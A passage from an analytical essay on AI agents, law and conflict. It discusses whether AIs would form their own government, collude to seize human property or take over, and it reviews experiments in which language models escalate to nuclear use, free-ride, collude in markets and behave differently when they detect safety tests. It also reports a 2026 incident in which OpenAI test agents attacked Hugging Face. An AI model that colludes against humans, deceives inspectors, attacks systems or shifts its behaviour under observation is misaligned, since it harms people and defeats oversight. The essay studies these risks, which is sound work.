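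According to *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, agents that are transparent enough to each other would have reasons of their own to adopt such programs, and none would do worse than under the trade it likes least. But this depends on assumptions about what the agents believe, which the Center on Long-Term Risk is still examining. The Center also fears that people or early AIs will rule out these remedies by mistake. For example, a developer might forbid an AI to change its goals without human approval, which would stop it from adopting a surrogate goal if no human were left to ask.

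### An AI government, or a single ruler

AI agents could also do what Hobbes advised and set up a common power. Goldstein describes how this might happen in stages. AIs might begin with strikes against companies that use their labour. They could then pool money for things that benefit them all, such as research into AI capabilities, and vote online on joint decisions. Next, they might form police forces to protect ordinary AIs from rogue humans and AIs. Once these forces were strong enough to resist a small state, they could make other AIs pay taxes. A very large corporation run by AIs might also reach this position.

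An AI police force could suppress many of the conflicts described above, because an agent that expected the police to step in would have less to gain from threats. But the police would not have the same reason to protect humans. People are safest under a monopoly on violence when its enforcers depend on them, and a government with an AI police force would depend on AIs for its money, officers and information.

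Hobbes's argument also requires that a coalition could hurt even the strongest individual, and this may not remain true. If one of ten equally powerful AIs doubled its resources every month while the others doubled theirs every two months, it would have more than the other nine combined in less than seven months. The nine would have reason to attack while they still could, but if they hesitated, the leader could rule without anyone's consent.

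*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), calls it a hard question whether one AI will dominate. Several AIs might also merge, or build one successor to represent them all. Any of these outcomes would end wars among AIs. But a single ruling AI would have no equals to keep peace with, so it would not need laws that might also protect humans.

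### Hanson's case for law over shared values

Robin Hanson thinks people are wrong to focus their worries on the values of future AI. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, a reply to the philosopher David Chalmers, he considers three reasons to fear robots with different values. The first is the old fear of strangers, which made sense when people could keep peace only with those they knew. The second is that richer beings might outbid people's descendants for scarce things such as houses by the sea. The third is war and theft.

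Hanson answers that people now live at peace with vast numbers of strangers through trade, contracts, law and treaties. These arrangements depend on commitments and on monitoring important acts. The parties must understand each other and know what behaviour to expect, but they don't have to want the same things. Different values can even reduce the risk of being outbid, since someone who prefers mountains will not bid for a sea view.

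He compares choosing future robots to choosing a country to live in. A person of working age wants a country that will pay for his skills and protect him from robbers. Someone about to retire cares less about selling his skills but still wants low prices and safe property. Neither would start by asking what the inhabitants believe about the meaning of life. While AIs are only somewhat more capable than humans, humans would want them as able, law-abiding partners. Once AIs are far more capable, humans would be like the retiree, with little to sell, but in a very rich economy even modest savings could support them comfortably.

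The argument works only if AIs have a reason to respect humans' savings, and Hanson thinks their need to live with one another would give them one. AIs would own property, make contracts and fear theft. If the same law protected AIs and humans, AIs could not break it to harm humans without weakening their own protection. Kolt expects AI agents to use ordinary contracts and courts when they deal with one another, and a shared law would have to start there.

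The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reads Hanson as accusing people who fear AI of arbitrary prejudice against outsiders. On this reading, Hanson believes AIs will resemble humans more than pessimists expect, because developers will shape them to fill human jobs and the law will restrain them as it restrains people. He also believes humans will change so much over the generations that people alive today would find their own descendants alien.

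Carlsmith takes the accusation seriously but thinks Hanson reaches his conclusion too quickly. An AI can fit into the economy without having human values, just as a man can do his job well and still want to murder his neighbours. More importantly, Carlsmith doubts that legal incentives would still restrain AIs that held most of the "hard power". If human values will drift until people alive today would find the results worthless, those people have a reason to seek more control over the future, which is the opposite of what Hanson wants.

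### When robbing humans would pay

Anyone defending Hanson's view has to explain why AIs that could rob humans would not. At first sight, they would rob a human whenever the human's land was worth more to them, after the cost of seizing it, than anything the human could sell.

This reasoning is about one AI and one human, with nobody else watching. Law changes the result when a large group commits to siding with whoever is being robbed. An AI that attacked a human would then face every other AI that upheld the law. Humans would not need to be strong themselves, as long as AIs with most of the power kept the commitment.

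A majority of AIs might still agree to rob only humans. An AI planning this would have to recruit allies without alerting those who would punish the plot. If 100 equally strong AIs share the world, the plotter needs 50 others for a majority. If each independently has a 5% chance of reporting the plot, the chance that nobody does is only about 8%.

AIs that robbed humans would also have to worry about being robbed next. Suppose 100 AIs each own 1 unit of wealth and all humans together own 5. Robbing the humans would raise each AI's wealth by 5%, but if it showed that majorities could rob minorities, an AI might later lose everything. Ignoring possible gains from further robberies, an AI does better to protect the humans if robbing them would raise its own chance of being robbed by more than about five percentage points. If humans owned 50 units, the threshold would be about 33 points. By this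 reasoning, humans would be safer with a small share of the world's wealth than with most of it, but they would start with most of it.

It is hard to tell how much of this happens in human societies. People rarely gang up to rob the old or the left-handed, but they may hold back out of pity or a wish to conform. Hated minorities are a better test. Majorities have often treated them terribly, though usually less badly than one would expect without any law. But even in those cases, most of the people upholding the law have some sympathy for others, and AIs may have none.

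### An agreement that leaves humans out

*If Anyone Builds It* replies that AIs could agree to respect one another's property and ignore everyone else's. A farmer who takes eggs from his hens does not get a reputation as a thief, because nobody thinks the hens own the eggs. Similarly, an AI that took a human's land might still deal honestly with other AIs, and they would know it.

The supplement also imagines a city whose laws give most of the property to mice and require humans to obey decisions the mice make by running over a board. Nobody could say when or how the arrangement would end, but the humans would probably be in charge before long. This is a good argument against the idea that AIs will leave humans in control of most of the Earth. It is weaker against Hanson, who asks only for a retirement income. The analogy is also limited because humans, unlike mice, can own shares, hire lawyers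 and write the first version of the law.

The abilities that help AIs keep peace with one another also make it easier for them to agree to rob humans. If AIs can inspect each other's code, a plotter can identify those that will not report it and approach only them. Each could commit to joining only if a majority did, so that none had to take the risk of going first. They could also agree never to rob another AI, and check that all of them meant it, so that none feared being the next victim. The reasons to hope for peace among AIs are therefore also reasons to doubt that this peace would protect humans.

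Humans could send an AI to negotiate for them, with code that the other AIs could read. But the humans would have to be sure that it was loyal to them. *If Anyone Builds It* doubts that humans could tell an honest design from one that would cheat them, even if the other AIs invited them to take part.

Human powers have made agreements of this sort. In the early 1770s Russia was winning a war against the Ottoman Empire, and Austria feared it would gain too much. Frederick II of Prussia favoured a settlement in which all three powers took land from Poland instead, and in 1772 they seized nearly a third of it. Russia and Prussia took more in 1793, and in 1795 the three powers divided what remained. They had avoided a war with one another over eastern Europe, and Poland ceased to exist as a state until 1918. The first seizure did lead to others, as a state afraid of being next would expect, but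 the three powers took the land from Poland each time and not from one another.

At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, fourteen governments, none of them from sub-Saharan Africa, agreed on rules for trade in the Congo basin and for new claims on the African coast. The conference helped Europeans divide the continent without fighting one another, though it did not draw most of Africa's borders. European agents collected treaties from African rulers, and European governments used these chiefly to support their claims against one another. By 1914 only Ethiopia and Liberia were independent. No two European powers had gone to war over an African colony since the conference, but millions of people had died in the Congo alone from violence, hunger and disease under Leopold II of Belgium.

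These cases show that a working system of law among the strong can exclude the weak, even when both are human and some of the strong object. Yet the excluded peoples survived, and most eventually regained their independence. Their conquerors wanted them as taxpayers, soldiers and labourers, but AIs might not want humans for any of these roles. In 1839 the great powers agreed to guarantee Belgium's neutrality, largely because each preferred an independent Belgium to one controlled by a rival, and the guarantee held until 1914. A similar rivalry among AIs might benefit humans if the AIs feared that seizing human land would upset the balance of power among themselves.

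### Drawing the line between AIs and humans

Whether AIs would exclude humans from the protection they give one another depends partly on how obvious the line between humans and AIs is. To join in robbing humans, each AI must expect the others to do the same. An obvious line makes it easier for them to settle on the same target, and it reassures them that they won't be robbed next.

Hanson advises blurring the line between humans and AIs. He wants them to live and work among each other, so that alliances of interest include both, and to settle disputes among AIs through the same institutions as disputes between AIs and humans. Mixed ownership would help, because if AI lenders held mortgages on human land and AI investors owned half the shares in human companies, seizing human property would also take wealth from many AIs. The line would blur further if AIs varied greatly and some people had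 merged with machines.

AIs may not see themselves as one side. A comment on Carlsmith's essay points out that clever people could in principle band together against everyone else, but they don't think of themselves as a group and have little to gain from becoming one. A reply to it says that humans might fare no better if AIs with bad goals acted separately, because each could still take what it wanted, as settlers in a new country often did without a common plan.

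Other measures would distinguish AIs from humans more sharply, including some that people recommend for safety. Salib and Goldstein would give AIs the right to own property but deny them privacy and the freedom to copy or improve themselves, so the law would have to record who was an AI. Any system that lets people prove they are human online would produce a similar record. Separate courts for AIs would go further, because AIs could then change the rules for human property without changing their own. Even if AIs and humans shared the same courts and their ownership was thoroughly mixed, AIs that could read one another's code but not a human's mind could still tell themselves apart from humans without relying on the law.

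## What present AI agents do when they face threats, sanctions and shared rules

Researchers can put today's AI systems into simulated wars, fisheries and markets and record what they do, though nobody can yet test how a powerful misaligned AI would respond to a threat. These experiments use language models such as GPT and Claude, which are AI systems trained on enormous amounts of text. A researcher describes a situation in words, and the model replies with a decision and usually its reasons.

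### Simulated wars

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) ran an early version with eight fictional countries, all controlled by copies of a single model in each simulation. On each of 14 simulated days, the countries could send messages and take up to three other actions, ranging from trade deals to nuclear strikes. The study tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, without telling them that the world was simulated. All five showed some escalation, and most escalated even when the simulation began without a conflict. The countries tended to build up their arms, and in rare cases one used nuclear weapons. Some of the reasons the models gave were familiar from the Cold War, such as the need to deter others or the advantage of striking first.

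Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, set three newer models against one another: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Their makers have since released stronger models. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two sides were fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

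On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced its own move, and then chose its actual move. It had 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on its opponent's capital and cities. Both sides moved at the same time. The table shows how often each model reached each level of escalation.

| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
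|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signals or more | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical nuclear use or more | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat to destroy cities or more | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Full nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

At least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 20 of the 21 games (95%), all except GPT-5.2's game against itself. This may overstate how often the models used nuclear weapons, because it also counts every more severe option, and two of those are only threats. Payne mentions three occasions when a model made such a threat before either side had used a nuclear weapon. If these came in separate games and neither side went on to use a nuclear weapon, the models used them in 17 games (81%).

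The simulation also included accidents, which made some nuclear moves up to three steps more severe than the model had chosen. Both of GPT-5.2's nuclear wars happened this way, after it had chosen a final warning in one game and a series of tactical strikes in the other. Gemini chose full nuclear war once, and Claude never did. The table counts accidents as the models' choices.

### Whether threats produced restraint

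Payne counted 285 conditional threats ("if you do this, we will do that"). The opponent de-escalated on the next turn after 27% of them. After moves of tactical nuclear use or above, it did so 18% of the time according to Payne's main text, but in 4 of 28 cases (14%) according to his appendix. He concludes that nuclear threats rarely deterred.

This is a harsh test of deterrence, because Payne counted a threat as a failure even when the opponent stayed where it was. Making an opponent retreat is compellence, which Schelling thought was harder than deterrence. Players also tend to make threats when a crisis is getting worse. The 27% figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often opponents de-escalated without being threatened.

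A record of carrying out threats made surprisingly little difference to whether threats led to de-escalation. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the threats and tended to do less than it had said. Claude made 34 and usually did more than it had said once it was using the nuclear options. Claude described GPT-5.2 as a bluffer in its private notes, yet GPT-5.2's threats led to de-escalation 27% of the time and Claude's 29%.

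The lack of concessions is more worrying. Eight of the 30 options were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model ever chose one. The mildest move any model made was to return to its starting positions, which accounted for about 7% of all choices. In the bargaining model, a losing side can still prefer a poor settlement to fighting on, and peace often depends on it accepting one.

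But Payne's rules gave the models little reason to concede. On each turn, the side that took the more severe action generally gained ground, and a side that got far enough ahead won outright. Nuclear strikes wore down both armies, but civilian deaths did not affect who won. So *L*, the loss from retaliation in the condition for deterrence, was small. In one scenario, the players were also told that whoever struck first would probably survive and that whoever hesitated faced annihilation. The models may have escalated simply because it was a good strategy under these conditions.

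GPT-5.2's behaviour depended heavily on whether the game had a deadline. In games without one, it held back and lost all four of its contests with the other models. In games with a deadline, it reached the level of tactical nuclear use every time and won six out of eight. In one of them it reasoned that using nuclear weapons was extremely dangerous but that the alternative was certain defeat. Its restraint lasted only as long as there would be another turn. A similar change would be dangerous in an AI that expected its owner to shut it down on a known date.

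Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from the stories that came with them, which included an imminent nuclear attack and a plot to overthrow the player's government. He thinks 21 games are enough to identify the main patterns but too few for statistical confidence in all his findings.

### Where the escalation comes from

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) suspect that the models fail to de-escalate because of the texts they were trained on. The classic books on nuclear strategy, including those by Schelling and Jervis, are largely about threats and resolve. Far fewer writers explain how to accept a defeat, or how to end a nuclear war after the first few explosions. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public to convince their rivals, while officials express their doubts in private meetings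 that models cannot learn from.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, offer a different explanation. They work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American centre for nuclear weapons research, and ran a wargame with AI players. Two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, had a long and bitter border dispute. The players set their own aims and described their moves in their own words instead of picking from a list. They carried out some nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. When Red was given new tactical nuclear weapons, the players avoided war again, this time without demonstrations. Finally, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the game turned nuclear.

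This suggests that the models escalate to achieve the goals people give them, rather than from a general preference for war. However, League and Dawson ran each of the three cases only a few times, and their game differed from Payne's in the form of the moves as well as in the goals. They say they do not know which difference mattered. Even if they are right about goals, the finding is only partly reassuring, because a government is unlikely to put an AI in charge of a crisis without giving it a goal.

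*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two non-technical interventions substantially reduced models' escalation in an existing wargame. If simple changes can reduce escalation, they may also be able to increase it. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), earlier researchers found that rewording the description of a crisis, or running it again, changed what models decided. Some models also recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. The language doesn't change what anyone stands to gain or lose, so incentives cannot explain that difference.

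### Sharing and punishing

Other experiments give agents something to share and a way to punish those who take advantage. The simplest punishment is to stop cooperating. Payne describes an earlier study in which he and Baptiste Alloui-Cros had language models play tournaments of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, recording nearly 32,000 decisions. Google's Gemini exploited opponents that always cooperated and retaliated against those that defected. OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this put them at a serious disadvantage. The threat of losing cooperation would therefore have restrained Gemini's opponents much more than those of OpenAI's models.

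In larger groups, each member may prefer to leave punishment to others. Imagine a game in which four players have 20 tokens each, and every token put into a common pot pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four. If everyone contributes everything, each ends up with 32. If one player keeps all 20 while the others contribute everything, that player gets 44 and the others get 24. If players can then pay 1 token to take 3 away from someone else, cancelling the free-rider's extra 12 tokens costs the group 4, and each of the three contributors would like the other two to pay.

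People often pay to punish others. In *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions* (2006), Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach let people choose between a group whose members could punish one another and one whose members could not. Only about a third chose the group with punishment at first, but by the end more than nine in ten had joined it, and they were contributing nearly everything they had to the shared pool.

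*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) adapts this kind of game for language models. Some ordinary models kept cooperating at a high level, but models trained to reason at length before answering tended to free-ride, even though they had the same ability to punish and reward one another. An institution that relies on its members for enforcement may do little to restrain agents that calculate their own advantage more carefully. This weakens the hope that more capable AI would naturally see the benefits of cooperating, though the experiment used early reasoning models.

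Two simulations from 2024 gave agents more freedom. In GovSim, by Piatti and colleagues, five agents fish a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes of fish. Whatever they leave doubles by the next month, up to that limit. If each agent takes 10 tonnes a month, the lake recovers fully each time. If each takes 12, by the third month there are too few fish for all of them to take 12 again.

The agents in GovSim shared a resource, such as a fishing lake, and could talk to one another, but they had no police or court. Most models exhausted the resource, and even the most successful sustained it in fewer than 54% of runs. Talking helped, as did prompting the agents to consider what would happen if everyone fished as much as they did. The prompt improved behaviour without any sanction, perhaps because many of the agents were failing to think ahead rather than trying to cheat.

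In *Artificial Leviathan*, Dai and colleagues tested something closer to Hobbes's argument. Their agents needed food and land and could farm, trade or rob one another. They robbed one another a lot at first, but over time they submitted to a single ruler and became much more peaceful. The new authority did change their behaviour, but the models may also have been repeating a story from their training data. In League and Dawson's AI games about the Napoleonic Wars, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier. Models trained on Hobbes and his many commentators might submit to a ruler for the same reason.

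### A written ban and an enforced one

*Institutional AI* (2026) compares instructions and sanctions directly. Its agents run competing firms, which can collude by dividing the market between them. Doing so can raise every firm's profit. Suppose two firms each sell the same two products, which cost nothing to make, and each product's price is 120 minus the total number of its units on sale. If the firms compete, each sells 40 units of each product at a price of 40 and earns 3,200. If each leaves one product to the other, it sells 60 units at a price of 60 and earns 3,600, while customers pay 50% more per unit.

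The researchers ran the market under three conditions. Some agents faced no rule against collusion, and others had a ban written into their instructions. For the rest, the researchers published rules, enforced them while the market was running, and kept a permanent record that nobody could alter. Enforcement reduced collusion compared with both the written ban and the absence of any rule.

This is the best evidence among these experiments that an institution can restrain AI agents when instructions fail. It fits Hobbes's view that promises need a power to enforce them. But the researchers supplied that power, and the firms could not overthrow it. A real authority over AI agents would have to stay stronger than any group of them, and the agents might be able to deceive its inspectors or help write its rules. The fines also only worked on agents whose goal was to make money, and an agent with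 a different goal might pay the fine and keep breaking the rules.

### Role-play and real stakes

The threats in Payne's games were aimed at the fictional countries the models played, and nothing happened to Claude when it lost a simulated war. The games show a model's account of what a leader in that position would or should do. They cannot show whether the threat of being shut down, or of losing something it was trained to pursue, would restrain the model itself. Payne also suggests that fear restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, and that a model may reason about nuclear war without feeling fear.

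Presenting a decision as a game may also change how models behave. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a test in which only one of two countries has nuclear weapons, so its rival cannot retaliate in kind. Several models refused to answer when the researchers asked directly whether to launch a strike, but all nine took part when they presented the decision as a move in a board game. Wargames may therefore exaggerate how aggressive the same models' advice to a real government would be. They could also understate it, because a model that recognises a safety test may behave unusually well. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) reports that such tests affect how models judge war.

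League and Dawson point out that every run of a model has the same biases, so repeating a game a thousand times measures that model more precisely but doesn't remove its bias. A society of copies has a similar weakness. In the earlier example of a plot to rob humans, the plotter had only about an 8% chance of recruiting 50 independent AIs without being reported. If the 50 were copies that always made the same choice, the chance would be 95%.

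But copies do not always take the same side. In Rivera and colleagues' wargame, copies of one model armed against each other because the researchers had given them different countries to lead. In Payne's tournament, a game between two copies of Claude reached nuclear use on the fourth turn, and one copy had won by the seventh. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signals. Whether copies cooperate seems to depend on the model and the roles people give them.

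In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test did real damage when they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, according to Greenblatt (2026), who investigated it with two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Some of the other 500 may never have had the chance to join, so their absence is weak evidence of restraint. But METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes one agent that suspected another of malicious behaviour and decided to take no part.

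One agent's refusal does little to protect the victim if the others continue the attack. OpenAI says it concluded only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its agents were probably responsible. If any agent reported the others, the report did not stop the attack.
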